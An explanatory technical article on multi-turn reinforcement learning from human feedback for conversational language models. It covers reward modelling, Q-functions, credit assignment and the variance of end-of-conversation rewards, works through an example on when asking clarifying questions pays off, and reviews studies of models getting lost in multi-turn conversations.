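# Multi-turn RLHF for conversations: delayed rewards, Q-functions and the limits of bandit-style training

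## What does RLHF optimise, and what changes when a conversation has many turns?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' replies. It suits tasks where nobody can write a rule for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it famous. Developers now use it as one of several stages of post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

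In standard RLHF, the model receives a prompt, writes one reply and gets a score, which ends the episode. The next prompt is unrelated. In many real conversations, the effect of a reply becomes clear only later. A tutor's hint may help the student three messages later or never, and a support agent may learn that a repair failed only when the customer comes back to complain. The standard method can miss these delayed effects because it scores each reply before the conversation continues.

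### From comparisons to a score

Many later recipes descend from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI trained before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For 33,000 prompts, labellers also ranked four to nine candidate replies from best to worst. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model, over 31,000 prompts, so that its replies scored higher. Labellers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT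 model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A ranking has to become a number somewhere, and the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons, does that work. It gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance that a labeller prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

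A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over the pairs. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

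Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model's target is fairly noisy. More importantly here, that target is how a labeller who has read the prompt and the reply would compare that reply with others, so it doesn't include anything that happens after the reply.

The language model under training is the policy, the rule that gives the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of each reply to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

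$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the prompts come from a fixed collection and the replies from the policy itself. The expectation is the average score. The KL term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the policy's own replies, of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so it grows when the policy favours replies that the reference model would rarely produce. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty, a policy can wander off into replies unlike anything in the reward model's training data, some of which happen to score very well and read very badly.

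### Why a reply of a thousand tokens is still one decision

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a gambler picks one machine from a row, collects whatever it pays and starts afresh. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets a clue before choosing. Each round consists of seeing a context, choosing an action and receiving a reward, and then it ends. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training set-up as a "bandit environment", in which the model receives a prompt and gives a response, and the episode ends.

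A model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a reply may run to a thousand tokens. The bandit label therefore looks wrong at first, because writing a reply is a sequence of decisions. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) formalises it as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions in which each action affects the next state as well as the reward. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this environment has no dynamics to explore, because the transition is deterministic and known in advance.

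An MDP this free of surprises folds up into a bandit. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

and raising the log-probability of a reply just means raising the sum of those of its tokens. If the score arrives only after the last token, a trainer who counts each token as an action and a trainer who counts the reply as a single action are maximising the same number. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues from the late score to the single-action view. *DPO Meets PPO* prefers tokens, because separate tokens can then carry separate rewards, and that may well help a model learn faster. Neither choice brings in anyone else. Between the first token and the score, only the model acts.

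Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. Lambert notes that virtually all RLHF implementations set $\gamma$ to 1, which turns discounting off. The score applies to the whole reply, so there is no reason to discount some of its tokens for their position. He expects that discounting may matter again for agents whose successive actions are separate decisions.

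### A conversation as a series of decisions

Once the user writes back, the folding stops working. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, set up a conversation as an MDP whose unit is the turn: one complete message by the model, followed by the user's reply. The state at turn $t$ is the whole history,

$$s_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \ldots, x_t),$$

where each $x$ is a message from the user and each $a$ a message from the model. The action $a_t$ is the model's next complete reply. Then the user reads it and writes $x_{t+1}$, which comes from a distribution $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$ that nobody has written down, and both messages join the history to make the new state. The conversation ends after $H$ turns. This number is the horizon, the count of decisions between start and finish. Only then does a reward arrive, for the transcript as a whole.

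The main new element is the random transition, because a user may well respond differently to the same reply after the same history. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses much the same structure but treats the opening prompt as a separate, fixed context. *SeeUPO* (2026) draws the same boundary. When each action is a whole reply, a single-turn task is a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task is a standard MDP.

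Gao and colleagues fix the number of turns, whereas Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, let a conversation stop as soon as an outcome appears, such as a purchase or the end of a support problem. They treat the outcome signal as part of what comes back with the user's message, and they discount later rewards.

The user's next message depends partly on things that never appear in the transcript, such as what the user really wants and how much patience they have left. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives this hidden part its own symbol. If we instead use the full history as the state, the transition probabilities include the uncertainty about the user, and the mathematics still holds. But long histories almost never repeat exactly, so any estimate of how well a conversation is going has to generalise from other conversations.

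Li and colleagues also distinguish interactive tasks from static ones. Some benchmarks have several turns, but their designers wrote the user's messages in advance, so the second question stays the same however the model answers the first. A task with many turns is sequential in the sense that matters here only if the model's reply changes what the user does next.

### One vague question, worked through

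Suppose a user writes, "How do I get my deposit back?" The deposit might be with a landlord or a car-hire firm. The model can guess and answer at once, or ask who has the money. The numbers in this example are invented. Answering at once solves the user's problem 40% of the time. If the model asks, the user supplies the detail 90% of the time and otherwise leaves. Once the model has the detail, its answer solves the problem 80% of the time. The model receives a reward of 1 at the end of the conversation if the problem is solved and 0 otherwise.

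The return is the total reward from a given turn to the end of the conversation,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

which with $\gamma = 1$ is here simply 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The Q-function is the return to expect from giving a particular reply in a state and then following a given policy:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big].$$

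For answering at once, Q is 0.40. For asking, it is $0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.72$.

The value function V is the expected return from a state before the policy has picked its reply, so it averages Q over the replies the policy might give. If a policy asks 20% of the time, its value is $0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.72 = 0.464$. The advantage of a reply is Q minus V, or how much better that reply is than the policy's average reply in the same state.

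| Reply | Probability | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.064 |
| Ask for the detail | 0.20 | 0.72 | +0.256 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the advantages add up to zero, as they must, since they measure distance from an average.

Asking a question earns no immediate reward, so its value of 0.72 comes entirely from what the user and the model do afterwards. A discount factor would lower that value, because success after a question comes one turn later. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it falls to 0.648, and if $\gamma$ is below about 0.56, answering at once has the higher value. Discounting therefore acts as a penalty for taking up the user's time, and whoever sets $\gamma$ is deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much the annoyance of an extra turn should count against asking.

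Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) studied a real version of this choice in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. In ordinary preference collection, annotators read the history and rank candidates for the next reply. The researchers suspected that this leads annotators to favour complete but presumptuous answers over questions, and that models learn to do the same. They instead labelled candidates using later turns. A simulated user answered the clarifying question, the model replied again, and the label depended on whether the final answer matched what the user had meant. Ties went to the direct answer, so that models would not learn to ask needlessly.

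Training on these labels raised F1, a measure of overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, by 4–5% over training on standard labels across three base models of seven or eight billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions, and GPT-4 played the user in the tests. This is decent evidence that the labels matter, but weaker evidence about how real people react to a chatbot that asks questions.

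### How a policy learns from conversations

In practice nobody knows the 40% or the 90%. The trainer has only conversations and the way they turned out. Policy-gradient methods work from those directly, by changing the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that makes a reply more likely. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how far. In the deposit example, each step makes asking more common, and the policy's value rises from 0.464 towards 0.72. Using the raw return instead of the advantage would give the same update on average, but with more noise.

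In Lambert's derivation of this formula, the probability of a transcript is the product of the policy's probabilities for its replies and the environment's probabilities for its responses, which in a conversation are the user's messages. The user's part drops out when we take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to the model's parameters, because it does not depend on them. A trainer therefore needs no formula for how users behave. But the expectation is still taken over conversations, so someone has to write the user's messages in each one.

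To estimate advantages, many systems train a critic, a learned model that estimates V or Q. Monte Carlo estimation fits the critic to returns from finished conversations. After the model asks for the detail, the return is 1 in 72% of conversations and 0 in the rest, so the returns average to the correct value, 0.72. Temporal-difference (TD) learning can update the critic before a conversation ends, because it fits the critic to the immediate reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$.

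Suppose the critic already assigns a value of 0.80 to the state in which the user has named the landlord. The question then receives a target of 0.80 as soon as the user replies, or 0 if the user leaves, and the average is again $0.9 \times 0.80 = 0.72$. Subtracting the value of the state before the question gives a TD residual of $0.80 - 0.464 = 0.336$ if the user replies and $-0.464$ if the user leaves. Their probability-weighted average is 0.256, which is the advantage of asking. Lambert, writing about single replies, can set the advantage equal to the residual because appending a token has only one possible result. When the next state depends on how the user responds, the two are equal only on average.

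TD targets are less noisy than final outcomes, but they include any error in the critic's estimates. If the critic rated the state after the user's reply at 0.42 instead of 0.80, the target for asking would average 0.378, slightly below the value of answering at once, and the policy would learn to stop asking. Jiang and colleagues chose Monte Carlo returns for their method because they considered TD learning computationally demanding and potentially unstable with language models.

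It also matters which policy produced the training conversations. On-policy data come from the current policy, and off-policy data come from other or earlier ones. Q covers a reply and everything the policy does afterwards, so its value depends on which policy continues the conversation. Suppose an older model asked the same question but used the answer poorly, succeeding only half the time once it had the detail. The estimate of Q for asking from its logs would be 0.45, which is correct for the older model but far too low for the new one.

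Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by training each round on new conversations generated by the current policy. If the conversations came from a different policy, they would need a correction, such as reweighting the data or using a TD method. Exact on-policy training is rare even for single replies. Lambert explains that large systems generate replies on some machines while updating the model on others, so the replies tend to come from a slightly older version of the model.

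### Two ways to make a conversation look like a bandit

One-step tools are mature and convenient, and developers have two ways of squeezing a conversation into them.

RLHF can treat each reply in a conversation as a separate problem. The history is the context, the next reply is the action, and a labeller or reward model scores that reply. Gao and colleagues describe a common form that treats everything before the last reply in a logged conversation as one long prompt and trains the model only on the last reply. Because another model usually wrote the earlier replies, the histories in training differ from those the new policy will produce, a mismatch called covariate shift.

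The objective may change as well. In the deposit example, a labeller who considers only whether this reply solves the problem will give the direct answer 0.40 on average and the question 0. The best policy under that score always answers at once, so it solves 40% of cases when 72% was possible. More training data won't fix this, because the policy is already optimal for that score. A labeller who considers later turns would give the question some credit, but that credit would depend on a guess about how those turns would go.

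Developers can instead treat the whole conversation as one action. The trainer lets it run to the end, gives it a single score, and applies that score to every reply the model wrote. The user's messages stay in the transcript, but the update skips them. This method keeps the right goal. Conversations that open with the question score 1 in 72% of cases, compared with 40% for those that open with an answer, so training on enough of them will eventually favour asking.

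Credit assignment (working out which turns caused the reward) becomes harder when a whole conversation gets a single reward. If the model asks a good question and then botches the answer, both replies get the same low reward. In a twenty-turn conversation, one number covers twenty replies, so separating the good ones from the bad takes a great many conversations. Each conversation also needs a second party to write the other half, and Jiang and colleagues point out that real users are generally unavailable during training.

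## What goes wrong when each reply is trained as a separate problem?

A trainer who scores replies one at a time doesn't need anyone to write the user's messages, because they come from logged conversations. But the score leaves out how the reply affects the rest of the conversation, and the logged histories may differ greatly from the conversations the trained model will have.

### The missing part of the score

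The Q-value of a reply has two parts,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is what the reply earns on the spot and $s'$ is the state after the user has answered. A rater who looks only at the reply supplies the first part. The ranking of two replies then comes out wrong whenever the better-looking one leads to a worse position and the loss exceeds its head start. In the deposit example, the direct answer earns 0.40 now and nothing later, while the question earns nothing now and 0.72 later.

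Modest differences in score can change behaviour a lot. Under a KL penalty, the best one-step policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is a standard result that Gao and colleagues also build on. Suppose the reference model asks 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the rater scores the reply alone, the trained model asks in fewer than one conversation in 200 and solves 40% of problems. If the scores are Q-values, it asks in 86% of conversations and solves about 68% of problems.

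In this example, training makes asking more common only if the credit for the question's later benefits exceeds 0.40.

### Histories that another model wrote

One-step training on logged conversations usually trains only the last reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues note that its inventors trained only the last reply in Anthropic's multi-turn dialogues.

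Training only the last reply leaves the earlier replies untrained. The last reply's score doesn't miss any later effects, because nothing follows it. But this also means that nobody answers a question asked in that reply, so the question can't earn reward for what the answer would add. A trainer could cut the log after each turn and train every reply, but the scores for the early replies would again ignore their effects on later turns.

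When each reply is trained separately on logged conversations, the model being trained didn't write the earlier replies. Suppose the logs come from an older assistant that always asked who had the deposit. Every training history then contains that question and the user's answer, and the new model learns to write excellent final replies about landlords and car-hire firms. In use, it also has to write the first reply. It guesses that the deposit was for a hired car, and the user writes back, annoyed, that it was for a flat. The model now has to recover from its own wrong guess. No training history contained such a mistake, so the model's low error on the logs is weak evidence that it will recover well.

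Gao and colleagues describe this covariate shift and compare it to a known weakness of behavioural cloning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. Recordings of a good driver contain few examples of steering back from the verge, so a small mistake takes the learner into a situation it knows less about, where it makes larger mistakes. If each reply had a 5% chance of moving a conversation permanently into unfamiliar situations, 77% of conversations would still be in familiar ones after five turns and 60% after ten.

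Single-turn RLHF mostly avoids this problem because the policy doesn't write its own prompts. In a conversation, every prompt after the first includes the policy's earlier replies. This is true even when the user's questions are fixed in advance, a simplified setting that Gao and colleagues also tested. They found that training on the last turn worked better when the current policy had also written the earlier replies.

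### A user who answers back

A log contains what one user wrote after one particular reply. If the trainer swaps in a different reply, the next logged message no longer fits the conversation. For example, "Thanks, he's agreed to pay" makes no sense after "Who has your deposit?" The trainer can generate new replies, but the log doesn't contain the user's reactions to them. Even for the reply the user did see, it contains only one of many possible reactions.

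Zhang and colleagues built this variety into their experiment on clarifying questions. In one example, the word "football" makes a query ambiguous, and GPT-4 and Gemini both assume a meaning and answer. The researchers imagine several people who send the same query but expect different answers. If four meanings are equally likely, no single direct answer can suit more than 25% of those people, however capable the model is. A good clarifying question lets each person guide the model to the answer they wanted. The ambiguous queries in the test set had 3.7 acceptable answers on average.

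They score a clarifying question by the share of simulated people who end up with their expected answer,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the answer that person $i$ wanted and $\hat{y}_i$ is what the model says once that person has replied. This is an estimate of the question's Q-value in a conversation that ends one turn later. It averages over users, which a rater looking at a single reply can do only by imagination.

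### What models do when the details arrive late

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models perform when a user explains a task bit by bit. The researchers split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The tasks were writing Python code, database queries and calls to software tools, solving elementary maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. One maths problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready and gives the numbers in later messages.

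GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and wording it to fit the conversation. A conversation ended when the model being tested answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so the model could make several attempts.

Fifteen models worked through the instructions in three forms, ten times each: the original instruction, all the pieces as a list in one message, and one piece per turn. Scores on the list averaged 95% of those on the original, so splitting the instructions lost little information. When the pieces came one per turn, performance fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1 dropped from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 96.6 to 72.6 on code. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

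Most of the damage was to reliability. The researchers compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores for each instruction. The 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the gap between the two more than doubled. On average, a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction were 50 points apart. The gap was still about 30 points when the researchers minimized the randomness of the models' sampling. In a smaller experiment, two GPT-4o models got lost even when the instruction came in only two pieces.

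The transcripts suggest this happened because models answered before they had the details, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on their own wrong attempts. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. A rater might well like such a reply for its thoroughness, since the problems it causes appear only later in the conversation.

Newer models do better, but how much better depends on the test. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the experiment on newer models. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a steeper fall for GPT-5.2, from about 91% to 48.5% across four of the tasks, even though they revealed the pieces in a logical order.

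Later in the year, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reported a loss of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models on questions that require combining several facts. The relative loss was 17% when models answered from memory and 11.7% when they could use retrieved documents.

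Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, distinguished between revealing facts gradually and changing one's mind. Their simulated user could reveal a new detail, revise an old one or switch to a related task. Each kind of change happened twice per conversation, and the last message always returned to the original benchmark problem. GPT 5.5 answered correctly in the following percentages of cases.

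| What the user does | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals details late | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revises details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switches task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

There were only 50 software tasks, and 100 each for database queries and search, so differences of a few points may be noise. Still, the original problem has nearly disappeared in elementary maths, where GPT 5.5 lost three points when two details came late and more than eleven when the task switched twice. But in search, late details alone led to a loss of 19 points.

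These tests probably understate the value of asking questions. In the main experiments of Tack and colleagues, the user follows a script whatever the model replies. Laban's simulated user reacts to the model, but will eventually reveal every piece of information if the model keeps failing. A model can therefore do well by waiting, whereas a real customer who isn't asked a sensible question may leave.

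### Is one-step training to blame?

Laban and colleagues, who did not train any models themselves, found that models guess early and recover badly. Training on a short-sighted reward would produce this behaviour, but other causes could too.

A model's own earlier replies might confuse it. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,973 finished conversations. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged and asked the model to write its final reply again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, a small gain compared with the 14 to 22 points the five models had lost.

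That average combines large changes in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 51% of failed conversations into successes and 15% of successful ones into failures. Tool calls improved by 22 points, while code got worse by 13, perhaps because the model could no longer see its earlier drafts. So old replies matter a good deal in particular conversations but explain little of the average loss. The experiment doesn't settle the role of covariate shift, because a history full of "Acknowledged" is also unlike anything in normal training. The users also couldn't react to the edited replies.

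Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. They argue that training for helpfulness rewards a plausible guess about the typical user and discourages evasive replies. They also say that larger models or better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks the necessary information.

Their own remedy makes that last claim hard to accept. When a second model rewrites the conversation as one complete request, GPT-5.2's score rises from 48.5% to 72.6%. The rewriting model is given the same transcript, plus a few general rules drawn from earlier failures, so the transcript must already have contained much of the necessary information. If a prompted model can do the rewriting, training could presumably teach the assistant to do something similar.

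Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the cause because it changes the training labels. In their main comparison, each model started from the same fine-tuned version and learned from the same pairs of candidate questions, so only the rule for picking the better question differed. One rule used Starling, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, and another used the simulated outcomes. The table gives F1 scores.

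| Labels used in training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Starling, from the reply alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Outcome after the user's answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The Starling labels made almost no difference for two of the three models, while the outcome labels improved all three by at least five points. Judging the question alone was therefore a poor way to tell which question would help.

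However, every model in this comparison always asked a question, so the experiment didn't test whether raters prefer a confident guess to a useful question. Zhang and colleagues only "speculate" that current labelling practice explains why models rarely ask. In a separate run, models could choose between asking and answering. Outcome labels raised the share of queries on which Llama 2 asked a question from 12% to 56%, and F1 rose by three points. But the researchers didn't train a comparison model on single-reply labels and give it the same choice.

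Besides looking further ahead, the outcome check had access to the correct answers, while Starling is a general judge of chat replies. The advantage of outcome labels over Starling was also larger on unambiguous queries (about seven points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5), which is odd if the questions helped by resolving ambiguity. The simulated user, which had seen the target answer, may have given hints. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer itself, but this filter could have missed subtler hints.

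A cleaner test would train two copies of the same model, one on human ratings of single replies and the other on human ratings of finished conversations, and let both choose whether to ask a question or answer. Until someone runs this test, it is plausible that models answer prematurely because raters judge each reply without seeing how the conversation ends, but only some indirect evidence supports this.

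### When one-step training is good enough

One-step training is easier to run because each example needs only one new reply and one score, with no simulated user or further turns to generate. The alternatives can require enough computing resources to discourage even researchers who favour them. Gao and colleagues left PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, out of their comparisons because its critic, an extra network, needed so much memory.

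If the expected value of the rest of the conversation is the same whatever the model replies now, the second term in the formula for Q is a constant, and a trainer can drop it without changing the ranking of possible replies.

Many real turns may come close to this. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that, in logs of people talking to chatbots, 36.4% of user messages after the first could be answered without seeing the earlier conversation. When they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary, the new answers across four models were often as good as those written with the full history, and sometimes better, as judged by GPT-5.

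Including the full conversation history can make a model's replies worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a data-visualisation method, and later asked to use t-SNE, a different method, instead. With the earlier reply in its context, the model carried over a setting that belonged to UMAP and introduced a bug.

The 36.4% figure is only a rough guide to where one-step training suffices, because a message can make sense on its own and still be a consequence of the previous reply. For example, someone who gets a useless answer may type out the whole request again, and that message would count as self-contained.

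When turns affect one another, one-step training can still be correct if each reply is scored by its Q-value and the current policy generates the histories. The usual algorithms then work unchanged, because the score already includes the expected future reward. Gao and colleagues obtain such scores by continuing a conversation twice from the same point, with a different reply each time. On average, the difference between the two final rewards equals the difference between the replies' Q-values. The difference for any single pair can be far from that average, because much of what determines the final reward happens after the reply being scored.

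## Why does one reward at the end need so many conversations, and does more sampling solve it?

Scoring a finished conversation keeps the right goal, but the single score is a very noisy measure of how good any one reply was. Running more conversations averages out the noise, but it takes a great many of them.

### One reward shared by every turn

Let $S_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the direction in parameter space that makes the reply at turn $t$ more likely. Statisticians call this a score term, which has nothing to do with the scores a reward model gives. If a conversation of $H$ turns earns a single reward $R$ when it ends, the policy-gradient estimate from that conversation is

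$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=1}^{H} S_t.$$

The average of the single-conversation update over many conversations is the policy gradient. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a success makes every reply in the conversation more likely, including the bad ones, and a failure changes nothing.

When a conversation has rewards along the way, a standard way to reduce noise is to weight each reply only by the rewards that come after it, since a reply can't affect earlier ones. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, this leaves the estimate unchanged, because the return $G_t$ equals $R$ at every turn. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, makes this point about tokens, correcting an earlier claim that treating a reply as many steps adds variance. A discount factor would shrink the updates to early replies, but each reply would still be weighted by a rescaled copy of the same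 $R$.

How fast the noise grows with the horizon depends on some assumptions. Suppose that all turns share the same parameters, as they do in a language model, and look at one of those parameters. Suppose also that each score term has the same mean square $\sigma^2$, that a fraction $p$ of conversations succeed, and that single replies have only a small effect on success. Given the history, a score term averages zero, because making some replies more likely makes others less likely. The product of the terms from two different turns therefore averages zero as well, and only the squares survive:

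$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{H} S_t\Big)^2\Big] = H\sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \approx p\,H\,\sigma^2.$$

An estimate from a ten-turn conversation has ten times the variance of one from a single-turn conversation. If only one of the ten replies matters, the other nine add only noise.

Jang says that in the worst case, when all the terms are positively correlated, the variance grows with the square of the length. That can't happen under the assumptions here, because a reward between 0 and 1 can only shrink the sum of score terms, so the variance is at most $H\sigma^2$. The variance can grow faster if the reward itself gets larger in longer conversations, for example because it adds up a rating from every turn.

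### Five thousand conversations for two percentage points

Suppose that two replies to the same message lead to success 51% and 49% of the time. A trainer finishes $n$ conversations with each reply and compares the success rates. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{n} + \frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

For the 2-point gap to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.01. This makes $n$ about 5,000 per reply, or 10,000 finished conversations to compare one pair of replies. Even then, the measured gap would reach two standard errors only about half the time. For it to do so 80% of the time, the trainer would need roughly 9,800 conversations per reply.

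The number of conversations needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so large effects take far fewer to detect. In the deposit example, where asking beats answering immediately by 32 points, 18 conversations per reply are enough for the same two standard errors.

Longer conversations tend to shrink the difference that a single reply makes to the success rate. If good replies throughout a ten-turn conversation raise the success rate by 20 points, and each turn contributes equally, then a good reply at turn four adds 2 points. Detecting the 20-point difference takes about 50 conversations with the good replies and 50 without, while detecting the 2-point difference takes about 5,000 of each.

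These numbers apply to one decision studied in isolation. Training is less demanding, because a network can apply what it learns from landlords' deposits to car-hire deposits, and it can take many small steps in roughly the right direction without establishing that one particular reply is better. So 5,000 doesn't predict how many conversations a training run will need, but it does show why a trainer who has only a few thousand real conversations can't expect much from their final scores alone.

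### What baselines and GRPO leave behind

Subtracting a baseline $b$, such as the average reward, from $R$ makes the estimate less noisy. Because each score term averages to zero, this leaves the average gradient unchanged. With $b = p$, the factor $p$ in the variance becomes $p(1-p)$, which halves the variance at a success rate of 50% and cuts it tenfold at 90%. The variance still grows with $H$.

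Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples several attempts at the same prompt and uses their mean reward as a baseline. It subtracts this mean from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Applied to conversations, it gives every reply in a conversation the same score. If two of eight conversations succeed, each reply in those two gets +1.73 and each reply in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reply gets zero and the group provides no training signal.

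This removes the difficulty of the prompt, so an easy request no longer makes mediocre replies look good. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, work out what remains. If $\mu$ is the average reward for the prompt, the signal that reaches the reply at turn $t$ is

$$R - \mu = \underbrace{R - Q(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{luck and later replies}} + \underbrace{A(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{this reply's advantage}} + \underbrace{V(s_t) - \mu}_{\text{earlier turns}}.$$

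Only the middle term is about the reply. In the deposit example, $\mu$ is 0.464 and asking has an advantage of +0.256. When the model asks and then fails to solve the problem, which happens in 28% of the conversations that open with a question, the signal is

$$-0.464 = -0.72 + 0.256 + 0.$$

The update makes the good question less likely. The last term is zero only because this is the opening reply and every conversation in the group starts from the same prompt. Once the user has named the landlord, the state is worth 0.80, so the credit for the model's next reply includes +0.336 that the reply did not cause.

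Li and colleagues call the effect of earlier turns a bias, and it does bias the final reward as an estimate of how good one reply was. But the earlier turns don't depend on the current reply, so their effect on the gradient averages out over enough conversations, apart from distortions caused by small groups and by dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO's main problem with long conversations is therefore still that it needs a lot of them.

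### Branching from the middle of a conversation

A trainer can remove the effect of earlier turns completely by comparing replies to the same history. The trainer saves the conversation at some turn, has the model write several replies from that point, and continues each into a separate finished conversation. Returning to the saved point is called a reset. VinePPO, a method for training mathematical reasoning, does much the same from the intermediate steps of a solution.

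The number of turns to sample depends on where the conversation branches. Sampling four new replies at each turn of one ten-turn dialogue, and continuing each reply once to the end, gives 40 continuations. Those from turn one run for ten turns and those from turn ten for only one, so the total is $4 \times 55 = 220$ turns. If the new conversations also branch four ways at every turn, the tree ends in $4^{10}$ conversations, more than a million. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) rule out full trees for this reason in *MICA*, their work on emotional-support dialogue.

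A sparse tree needs only a manageable amount of compute. *AT2PO* (Zong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search for information, starting with ten complete attempts at a question. It then picks the six turns where the model's choice of words was most uncertain and restarts from each. It repeats this branching step once, which gives 22 finished attempts. A restart from halfway takes about half the compute of a full attempt, so the total is about the same as for 16 full attempts.

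Branching removes the noise from the turns before a reply but not from the turns after it, so a single continuation per reply still gives a noisy outcome. If two replies differ by 2 points, the trainer would again need 5,000 continuations of each to tell them apart. Doing this at all ten turns of a single dialogue would mean generating 550,000 turns.

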